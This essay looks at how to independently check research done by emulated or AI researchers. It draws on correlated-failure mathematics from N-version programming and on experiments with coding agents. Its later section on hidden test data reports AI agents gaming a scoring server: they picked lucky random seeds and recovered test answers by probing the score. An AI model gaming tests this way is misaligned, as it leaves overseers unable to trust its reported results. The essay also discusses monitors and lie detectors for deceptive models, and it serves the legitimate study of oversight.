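# Independent checks on the work of an emulated researcher

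## What an emulated researcher is, and why copies are weak checks on each other

An emulated researcher is a computer imitation of a particular person that does research in that person's place. The idea comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some writers in the field worry that alignment research will need far more expert hours than living experts can supply. A computer could run many copies of the imitation at once, perhaps faster than a human thinks. The hope is that if the person is careful and honest, the copies will be too.

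The copies also inherit that person's mistaken assumptions. One copy's approval of another's paper therefore gives an outsider much less evidence that the paper is sound than a different scientist's approval would, and a thousand more approvals from copies don't fix this. Nobody has yet built an emulated researcher, so the evidence about how one would err comes from human subjects and today's AI models, and it applies only by analogy.

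### Two routes to an emulation

One way to build an emulated researcher is to emulate a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A simulation matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing those dynamics. To build an emulation, researchers would need recordings of neural activity from the living animal, a wiring map made by cutting its dead brain into extremely thin slices and imaging them, and a computer model that fits both.

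Researchers have made some progress with small animals. Complete wiring maps exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for adult fruit flies, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at single-spike resolution. Datasets that join wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, which is a problem for a plan to emulate one particular individual. The newest large effort on humans is still at the data-gathering stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each. Much of that will be functional MRI, which Zanichelli and colleagues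 consider too coarse for emulation.

The other route uses a person's writing instead of their brain, and trains or prompts a language model to produce more like it. By the definition above, the result is a simulation rather than an emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Still, people who write about alignment tend to treat the two routes as versions of one plan, and "emulated researcher" covers both. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* even combines them. It proposes training an imitator on a person's actions together with readings from that person's brain, and making the readings increasingly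 out of date as training goes on, so that the imitator has to predict the person's choices instead of getting them from the readings.

Several groups have tried to emulate scientists by imitation. The system in *MirrorMind* (2025) stores a scientist's papers in searchable pieces, along with summaries of how the scientist's thinking changed over the years and a graph of favoured concepts and methods. For each question, software loads the graph, finds the relevant period, retrieves passages and gives all of this to a language model.

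In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers to test whether models can reproduce a person's way of thinking. They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked for the reasoning behind a paper on a topic the researcher had only recently taken up. Three senior PhD students rated 100 outputs per method and judged that 2 percent of GPT-5.1's outputs and none of Qwen-3-235B's successfully transferred the researcher's way of thinking. More than half of each model's outputs either just imitated the researcher's old papers or had nothing to do with the researcher's thinking. When the models could also see the researcher's other papers on the new topic, GPT-5.1 reached 4 percent. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and stronger models have come out since, but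 a model scoring 4 percent would have to improve a lot to reproduce a researcher's thinking reliably.

Imitating someone's conversation has gone better. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat system from ten years of one author's messages, and 20 friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the author. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is indistinguishable from guessing in so small a sample. The discussion topics included getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so a good score is weak evidence of research ability. Neither approach yet reproduces a human researcher.

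### What trust in a person covers

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a proposal to upload human brains before 2040. Its organiser describes the appeal of the plan as running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. There might also be better grounds for trusting the intentions of an upload that began as a human than those of a language model.

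*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes two ways to gain assurance about a piece of work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, as when someone checks a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to follow its claims. Process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced the work, which for the textbook means the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real judgements mix the two. For example, an employer may be able to find innocent bugs in an employee's code but not bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The review still works if the employer also has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any.

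This sort of evidence is often easy to get about human colleagues, because people can usually tell that a colleague is trying to do good research and isn't just gaming the reviewer. It may be much harder to get about an AI, and imitation is one way to do so. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the output of Bob, a top alignment researcher, until people trust it to act like Bob even on problems where they cannot judge the output directly. This would be a fast path to automated alignment research if it worked, but he calls that a very open question.

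Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* records an exchange from late 2022 in which Soares, a committed pessimist, argued that training an AI to do frontier research would by default make it dangerous. Karnofsky thought this much less likely, but both agreed that a fully faithful imitation of an alignment researcher should be safe, because the researcher reliably avoids obviously dangerous actions. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* similarly relies on the expectation that an emulation will go on caring about the same people and problems as the original.

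All of this concerns motives. We have good grounds to think that Bob's copies won't sabotage the work or flatter whoever reads it, and a reviewer who can rule out sabotage has a far easier job. But nobody in these discussions argues that Bob is right, and his good faith doesn't protect the work from innocent bugs.

Process evidence does bear on correctness to some extent. Bob has a track record, and a result from someone who is usually right deserves more belief than a result from a stranger. But a track record gives only an overall rate and doesn't identify the bad papers. Bob's record also reflects other people's checks on his work. Colleagues talked him out of some ideas, referees sent papers back, and other laboratories failed to reproduce a result or two. Nobody knows what the rate would be if copies of Bob reviewed one another without those people.

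### An invented paper, with slips and blind spots

Suppose copies of Bob write a paper about a lie detector for language models. The detector is a small program that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers a question, and flags answers it classifies as deceptive. The paper contains six claims.

1. The detector classifies 95 percent of 2,000 test answers correctly.
2. The code does what the text says.
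3. A theorem bounds the detector's error rate under stated assumptions.
4. The detector responds to deception, and not to something that accompanies deception.
5. The detector will work on the next, larger model.
6. "Deception", as defined in the paper, covers the behaviour that matters.

In this example, two things go wrong. First, one copy loads the wrong file, so forty of the test answers are also in the training data. This is a slip, a chance error that the same person would often catch on a second look. Bob knows that test data must stay out of training, so another copy reading the code fresh notices the file name and fixes it.

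The other fault is in how the copies collected deceptive answers. They told a model to lie and recorded its answers, because Bob has always done it that way. Bob has never considered that a detector might learn to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lying itself. This is a blind spot, meaning a kind of error that a person, and therefore every copy of that person, almost always makes or overlooks. When the second copy reads that part of the paper, it sees the procedure it would have chosen itself and doesn't question it.

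Psychologists have measured something close to this contrast in people. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which participants answered eight general knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, had to give a second, different guess for each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger for people who gave their second guess three weeks later. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* extends the result to face matching, where combining several decisions by the same observer also improves accuracy. A fresh copy that hasn't seen the first copy's reasoning is probably a bit like the person three weeks later, which makes it useful for catching slips.

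The gain from averaging one person's repeated estimates can vanish as that person gets better at the task. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked participants to estimate the number of asterisks in displays of 50 to 100. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging across different people improved it more. In a second experiment, participants first did twelve practice rounds with feedback. They became much more accurate, but averaging their own estimates no longer helped, because they gave almost the same answer each time. Averaging across people was still more accurate than a single estimate. Twelve practice rounds don't make someone an expert, and estimating a number is very different from reviewing a paper. Still, the result is a concern for the emulation plan, which would copy a very good and very consistent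 researcher.

Adding more copies doesn't solve this problem. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains why for crowds in general. A crowd's average is good when some members guess too high and others too low, but members whose judgements are highly correlated tend to err in the same direction. Much the same is true of reviewers. A copy will miss the problem with the instruction to lie almost every time, though among ten thousand copies a few may notice it. Since thousands of others see nothing wrong, anyone counting votes would take the few reports for false alarms, meaning that a check has marked a correct claim as wrong.

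### Errors that the imitation adds

So far we have assumed that the copies are faithful, with Bob's errors and no others, but present-day imitations of people make a different mix of errors from the people they imitate.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the participants and their twins new questions in 19 studies. The average correlation between a participant's answers and their twin's was 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, so most of the twins' apparent likeness to the participants came from the underlying model. The distortions the team found included stereotyping and what they call hyper-rationality.

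*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) looked at reasoning errors directly. One question asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27, but a hole has no dirt in it. Under 10 percent of the human sample got full marks on tests made of such questions. The team then had models answer as people described in profiles, which stated how reflective each person was. Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent got full marks, including those given profiles of the least reflective people. In runs with three other models, between 49 and 85 percent of the agents did. The agents also had to write out decisions about booking a restaurant or taking a medicine. In every run, at least 8 of the 15 behaviours the team coded were more common among the agents than among people, by 20 percentage points or more.

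If an imitation of Bob makes fewer errors than he does, that may well be good news for claims 1 to 3. But an imitation that doesn't make Bob's mistakes still makes its own, which come from the underlying model and which nobody learned about by working with Bob. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares* has an example of how this might look in research. An AI imitates an alignment researcher named Alice, who has just finished decoding every neuron in a network and must work out what to do next. If the imitation lacks whatever Alice would use at that point, it makes a move that resembles hers only on the surface, such as decoding the first neuron again, and thousands of copies would share that fault.

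Trust in Bob extends to the copies only to the extent that they are faithful, but more faithful copies also share more of Bob's blind spots. A less faithful copy may avoid some of them, but knowing Bob is then weaker evidence about its motives. Brain emulation changes this tradeoff somewhat, because a good emulation would make mistakes for the same reasons Bob does. But a brain model can meet the definition of an emulation and still be inaccurate, and current ones largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how circuits behave.

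### Five kinds of claim, four outside checks

Since the copies can't vouch for one another, the paper needs a test whose result doesn't depend on Bob's judgement. The appropriate test depends on the kind of claim in the paper.

Claim 1 is a measured claim, meaning that a stated procedure gave a stated result. It fails if someone repeats the procedure and gets 80 percent. Claim 3 is a deductive claim, meaning that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. It can be true even if no real model satisfies those assumptions. Claim 2, about the code, can be treated as either kind. A programmer can check it as a measured claim by running the code on cases with known answers, or as a deductive claim by writing down exactly what the code should do and proving that it does so.

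Claim 4 is the paper's explanation of the result. It is an interpretive claim, a claim about what a result means or what caused it, and it can be wrong even if the 95 percent figure holds up every time. Claim 5 is a generalisation claim, because it extends the result to cases nobody has tested yet. Claim 6 is a conceptual claim, a claim that a definition, a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) or a research question is the right one. If models mostly mislead people by leaving things out, and Bob's definition requires a false statement, then the detector can work as claimed and still miss most of the cases it was meant to catch.

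Slips are probably most common in claims 1 to 3, which involve a lot of code and algebra. Blind spots can occur anywhere, including in a theorem's assumptions, but they are easier to miss in claims 4 to 6, where there is less to rerun or recompute. Carlsmith likewise expects conceptual research to be the hardest kind to evaluate.

There are four outside checks to consider. An experiment compares a claim with what happens, for instance by running the detector on new answers and counting the errors. In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies every step of an argument written in a logical language. Living people can review the paper, ideally people whose training and habits differ from Bob's. AI models can review it too, provided they share no developer, training lineage or base model with the emulation.

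None of these is automatically outside. If copies of Bob choose the new answers for the experiment and get the deceptive ones by telling a model to lie, the detector will score about 95 percent again and the fault in claim 4 will remain.

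## How to measure whether two checkers miss the same errors

A check can be more or less independent of Bob's judgement, and the degree of independence can be measured. A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that it lets through. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, multiplying their miss rates gives the share that gets past both, 1 percent, only if the errors that the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second to catch than any other errors.

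Copies of one person plainly do not fail independently of each other. Engineers who build safety-critical software learned in the 1980s that strangers often don't either. They worried about common-mode failure, in which several components or checkers fail on the same case for the same reason. Their mathematics applies to reviewers with very little change.

### What a second copy adds

Suppose that 95 percent of the errors in the copies' papers are slips and 5 percent are blind spots. A copy misses a slip 10 percent of the time and a blind spot every time. These figures are invented for illustration.

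Suppose 95 percent of errors are slips, of which each copy misses a tenth, and 5 percent are blind spots, which every copy misses. One copy then misses 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1, or 14.5 percent of all errors. A second copy, reading without the first one's notes, catches nine tenths of the remaining slips but none of the blind spots, so both miss 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 5.95 percent. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 0.145 × 0.145, or 2.1 percent. Adding more copies can't bring it below 5 percent, because they all have the same blind spots.

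Now add an outsider, a rather poor reviewer who misses 40 percent of everything, slips and blind spots alike.

| Reviewers | Errors that get past all of them | Share of those that are blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 14.5% | 34% |
| Two copies | 5.95% | 84% |
| Three copies | 5.1% | 98% |
| Unlimited copies | 5% | 100% |
| One copy and the outsider | 5.8% | 34% |
| Unlimited copies and the outsider | 2% | 100% |

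The outsider is nearly three times as likely as a copy to miss an error, but slightly more useful than a second copy, because the second copy misses 41 percent of the errors that the first copy missed. A third copy misses 86 percent of the errors that the first two missed, while the outsider still misses only 40 percent of those.

The right-hand column matters to anyone who reads the papers afterwards. Blind spots make up one in twenty errors before review, but about five in six of those left after two copies have checked the paper. Review by copies therefore improves a paper, but the errors that remain are much more likely to be ones another copy can't find.

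All this assumes that a second copy could catch an error that the first missed through a slip. If a computer runs the same emulation from the same saved state on the same page, and nothing random enters the calculation, the second run will repeat the first exactly, including its slips. To avoid this, the runs would have to differ in some way, such as the order in which the copies read the sections.

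### The formula behind the example

The general result comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The hope was that different teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when some inputs are more likely than others to make a program fail. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the argument to procedures for finding faults in a single program, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

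Let m(x) be the probability that a given kind of checker misses an error of type x. E[ ] denotes the average over all errors, so common types count for more than rare ones. A single checker's miss rate is then E[m].

Take two checkers of the same sort, working separately. If we already know that the error is of type x, one checker's failure tells us nothing more about the other's chances, and the probability that both miss it is m(x) × m(x), or m(x)². Averaging over all errors gives E[m²]. The variance of m, which measures how much m differs from one type of error to another, is by definition E[m²] − E[m]². Rearranging gives

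E[m²] = E[m]² + Var(m).

Multiplying the two miss rates gives E[m]². A variance can't be negative, so the true joint miss rate is never lower than E[m]², and it equals E[m]² only if the checker is equally likely to miss every type of error. In the example above, E[m]² is 0.021 and the variance is 0.0385, which add up to 0.0595, the 5.95 percent in the table.

The two checkers fail independently on any given type of error, but their failures are correlated across all types. Littlewood and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty. If the first checker misses an error, that error is probably hard to find, so the second checker will probably miss it too.

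A low miss rate doesn't mean that a second, similar checker will catch what the first one misses. If a checker misses 30 percent of errors of every type, it and a second checker like it together miss 9 percent, as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Suppose another checker finds every error except those of one type, which make up 1 percent of the total. A second checker like it would miss the same errors, so the pair would still miss 1 percent, but multiplying their miss rates would give one in ten thousand.

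Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions of a program a voting system would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. They used a hypothetical population of versions that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, with some inputs harder than others. The system would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen with the varying difficulty.

Adding voters can also make the result of a vote worse. If more than half of all possible programs would get a particular input wrong, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain. The same applies to reviewers. If each copy of Bob has a 40 percent chance of noticing a certain error, requiring a majority of 101 copies to report it would catch it only about 2 percent of the time. Accepting a report from any single copy would almost certainly catch it, but somebody would then have to look into every false alarm from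 all 101 copies.

### Checkers of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs written by different methods. For two checkers of different kinds, with miss probabilities m₁(x) and m₂(x), the share of errors that get past both is

E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if errors that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. So two checkers can in theory do better than independent ones, but only if they are of different sorts.

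The outsider in the example misses 40 percent of every kind of error, so m₂ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Multiplying the miss rates is therefore correct, and 14.5 percent times 40 percent gives the 5.8 percent in the table. A different outsider might miss 60 percent of slips but only 20 percent of Bob's blind spots. This reviewer misses more errors overall, 58 percent, and together with one copy would let through 6.7 percent, which is more than two copies do. But after unlimited copies have caught all the slips, this reviewer brings the total down to 1 percent, compared with 2 percent for the first outsider. Which outsider to hire therefore depends on how many copies have already checked the work.

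Littlewood and colleagues analysed data from an experiment on railway signalling software in which the covariance was negative for one of the two programs. The experimenters put eight faults into each simulated program and trained some computer science students to check the code by reading it and others to test what the program did. The analysis used results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. For each fault, the share of students who missed it estimates m(x), and one can use those shares to calculate how many faults would get past any pair.

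| Pair of students | Faults missed by both, program 1 | Faults missed by both, program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, 81 percent of the checkers missed one of the faults, compared with 28 percent of the testers. For another fault, 15 percent of the checkers missed it, compared with 94 percent of the testers. Opposite patterns like these make the covariance between the two groups' miss rates negative. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair still did better than two people doing the same task. Replacing a checker with a tester helped in both programs, even though testers were worse than checkers on average.

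This experiment was small, with sixteen planted faults, and the results for pairs were calculated because the students worked alone. It also compared two methods of checking, whereas an outside reviewer of Bob's paper may well use the same method as Bob. It is also unsafe to assume a negative covariance in advance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify that assumption for a real system, and they expected the errors of different teams to be positively correlated in most cases.

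### Two experiments with one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known test of whether people who work separately make independent errors. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

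Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis appeared at both universities, so the cause wasn't a bad habit that students at one university had all learned. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they sometimes give different answers because the program's arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.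 The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and they ran those on a million random inputs. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

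Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which makes 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, different agents wrote the two programs. Changing the programming language didn't prevent these shared failures either.

Most of the errors came from one geometry problem. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often but not always the same. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. Agents from several vendors made this mistake. The specification is clear enough on this point, but the shortcut is tempting and usually works.

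Another fault had more to do with the specification's wording, which leaves open whether a program should measure an angle directly or use the angle that completes the full circle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers, they give different results in borderline cases. This caused programs written by one of the Gemini models to fail. Ron and colleagues call the specification ambiguous here, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had nothing to do with the common faults in their own experiment. They had written the specification carefully and revised it after an earlier study, but evidently left an ambiguity they hadn't noticed.

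Majority voting improved average reliability in both experiments, despite the shared failures. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, groups of three programs in the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68 percent of the groups never failed.

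The average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures in the experiment, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement came from two sound programs outvoting a bad one whose failures they didn't share. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three members had the same fault. In the terms used for Bob's copies, voting removed private errors very well but did little about shared ones.

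### Hard tasks, ambiguous instructions and shared minds

These experiments matter for the emulation plan because the students were all different people, and their errors still coincided far more often than expected by chance. So an outside reviewer who has never met Bob may well have some of his blind spots. This could happen in at least two ways. The task may have a hard part that most people get wrong, as they did with the geometry, or both may misread the same instructions in the same way.

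We can separate the effect of a hard task from the effect of using two copies of the same researcher. Suppose any researcher in the field would miss a certain error 70 percent of the time. Two strangers would both miss it 49 percent of the time, and so would two copies of one researcher, so copying does no extra harm. Now suppose half of all researchers always miss an error and the other half always catch it. Two strangers chosen at random would both miss it a quarter of the time, but two copies of a researcher chosen at random would both miss it half the time, because if one misses it, the other does too. Copying adds to the overlap only through errors of this second kind, on which researchers differ. An outsider therefore helps most where researchers disagree or have different habits, and much less where the whole field has the same habit.

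AI models show both effects. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, then discarded the programs that failed a few basic tests. For the rest, they put average reliability at 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for a majority vote among five programs from a mixture of models, where 1 would mean no failures. That gain is 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

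In the same study, some prompts asked the model to reason step by step, and others asked for unconventional or creative solutions. The wording made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. A language model is not an emulated person, but this suggests that simply telling one copy of Bob to play the sceptic may not do much to change what that copy overlooks.

Having a model work in a different formal language seems to help a little more. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports an experiment in which models translated programming tasks into precise logical specifications. When two translations into the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 percent of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1 percent on another. With two different languages, the figures were 21.9 and 5.7 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large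 Language Models* (2025) finds that models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so shared errors are not limited to programming.

It is therefore more useful to ask how many blind spots an outside check shares with the copies, since requiring it to share none is too strict. In the earlier example, unlimited copies leave 5 percent of errors, all of them blind spots. If the outsider shares none of these blind spots and misses 40 percent of the remaining errors by chance, 2 percent of the original errors remain. If the outsider shares half of them, it always misses that half and misses 40 percent of the rest by chance, so 3.5 percent remain. If the outsider shares them all, the review catches none of the remaining errors and the figure stays at 5 percent.

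One could estimate this for real reviewers roughly as the railway experimenters did, by having several copies and several outsiders separately review papers with known errors and recording who misses what. For each error, the share of copies that miss it estimates m₁, and the share of outsiders that miss it estimates m₂. The average of m₁ × m₂ across all the errors estimates the proportion that one copy and one outsider would both miss.

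Copies of Bob shouldn't plant the errors for this test, because they would plant the kinds that Bob knows about, and the test would make the copies look much better than they are. It would be better to use mistakes that other people have found in Bob's published work. For the lie detector paper, a suitable test case would be an older experiment of Bob's whose result, as a critic pointed out, came from the instructions given to the model.

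Even this sample contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out anything that Bob and all of his critics missed. The measured overlap will therefore tend to be too low, and so will any estimate of how many errors remain that relies on it. Adding test cases from fields with different habits would help a little, as would adding old papers whose errors came to light only when a later experiment failed.

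## Testing claims by experiment

To test a claim about Bob's lie detector by experiment, somebody has to turn the claim into a prediction, choose a measure and a comparison, run the test, analyse the numbers and decide what they mean. The only part that doesn't depend on what Bob or his copies believe is the number of answers the detector gets wrong once the answers, the detector and the scoring rule are fixed. If copies do everything else, they choose which question the experiment answers and decide what the result means.

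To make an experiment an outside check, we therefore mostly need to change the steps before and after the run. The known remedies come from human science and from recent studies in which people checked research done by AI agents. Those agents didn't imitate any particular person, so we can only draw analogies from their mistakes to those of Bob's copies.

### Writing the prediction down first

Claim 1 is easy to turn into a prediction that the detector will classify about 95 percent of newly collected answers correctly. If its true accuracy is 95 percent, the standard error on 2,000 answers is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point, so the new figure should usually fall between 94 and 96 percent. A result of 90 percent would be strong evidence against the claim.

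Claim 5, that the detector will work on the next, larger model, is much vaguer. The detector reads one model's internal activity, and a larger model will probably have a different internal layout, so somebody would have to retrain the detector first. It is unclear whether the retrained detector must reach 95 percent or only beat guessing, and how many new training answers it may use. If the copies decide this after seeing a result of, say, 80 percent, they may sincerely believe that 80 percent is what they meant all along.

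The usual remedy is to register the prediction by depositing a dated, unalterable plan before the experiment begins. Researchers often depart from their plans, however. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, summarise 67 reports by teams that tried to reproduce recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Fifty of the reports concerned articles with a registered plan. In 42 of these cases the published work deviated from the plan, and 17 of the 42 articles disclosed none of the deviations. Nearly all the plans named the hypothesis and the statistical model, but fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data. A useful plan needs that sort of detail, and somebody has to compare the plan with the finished paper.

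Software can do part of the checking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents write a short paper about each training method before trying it, and froze the text before any results came in. A monitoring model rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description. However, the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the check had limited independence, much like one copy of an emulated researcher checking another.

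Registration also does nothing for a badly chosen prediction, such as another 95 percent on answers from models told to lie.

### Letting someone else choose the test

Bob's assumptions also affect which measure he chooses. Suppose half of his 2,000 test answers were deceptive, and the detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive in ordinary use, then out of 100,000 answers the detector would correctly flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged answers would be deceptive. Claim 1 would still be true, but a different number would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to use the detector.

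The choice of comparison matters even more for claim 4, that the detector responds to deception and not to something that accompanies it. In Bob's data, every deceptive answer follows an instruction to lie and no honest answer does. A control experiment needs four groups of answers to separate the lie from the instruction. The table gives the share of each group that two imaginary detectors would flag if each were right about its own target 95 percent of the time.

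| Group of answers | A detector of lies | A detector of instructions to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model told to lie, and lies | 95% | 95% |
| Model not told to lie, and tells the truth | 5% | 5% |
| Model not told to lie, but lies | 95% | 5% |
| Model told to lie, but tells the truth | 5% | 95% |

Bob's paper contains only the groups in the top two rows, where both detectors are equally accurate. If all four groups are the same size, the detector of lies is still right 95 percent of the time, but the detector of instructions is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

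Collecting the other two groups takes some ingenuity. To get lies without an instruction, a tester could ask a model a question neutrally, to find out what it treats as true, and then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently, such as playing a salesperson with a faulty product. Chen and colleagues used a similar notion of deception, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. To get truthful answers that follow an instruction to lie, the tester could keep the cases where the model ignores the instruction. The detector might still be responding to pressure rather than to lying, so the tester also needs truthful answers given under the same pressure. Someone has to devise each of these controls, and each rules out one rival explanation.

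An outsider might expose Bob's fault without knowing what it is, though. Suppose several people who have never worked with Bob each collect 500 lies and 500 truths by whatever method seems natural to them. If one uses role-play and another uses a game with hidden cards, the detector will probably fail on the answers they collect, showing that something is wrong before anyone has guessed what. Asking the copies to list rival explanations can't do this, because they would list only explanations that occur to Bob.

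### Hiding the test data

Even a well-chosen test loses much of its value if researchers can adjust their method to it. An experiment that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in April 2026 shows how easily this happens. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplies, some of which are wrong. It is a small-scale version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

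(strong model after training − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The gap is very large, though the comparison is a bit unfair to the humans, who tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

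The agents couldn't see the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions to a server and receive a score as often as they liked. Some of them trained models from many random starting points, picked the luckiest and used it to train the next round. Agents also recovered individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Only an extremely strict limit, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours, suppressed this. The team disqualified the cheating it detected, but the winning score still comes from a test the agents had consulted many times.

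Some agents found giveaways in the data that none of the researchers had predicted. In a coding task, the model has to judge whether a program is correct. The team had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone couldn't predict the answer, much as the four groups above prevent the instruction from predicting the lie. But an agent worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct ones. On a maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.

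For maths and coding, the team also had a second test set of harder problems, intended to catch methods that only worked on familiar ones. The methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on it too, presumably because the same patterns ran through both sets, which the same people had built. Hidden data can't do much good in that case, and Bob's copies would build the same weakness into any answers they kept hidden.

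A more demanding test is to try a finished method on a different kind of task. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports results for the two best methods from the chat data. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but worsened coding performance.

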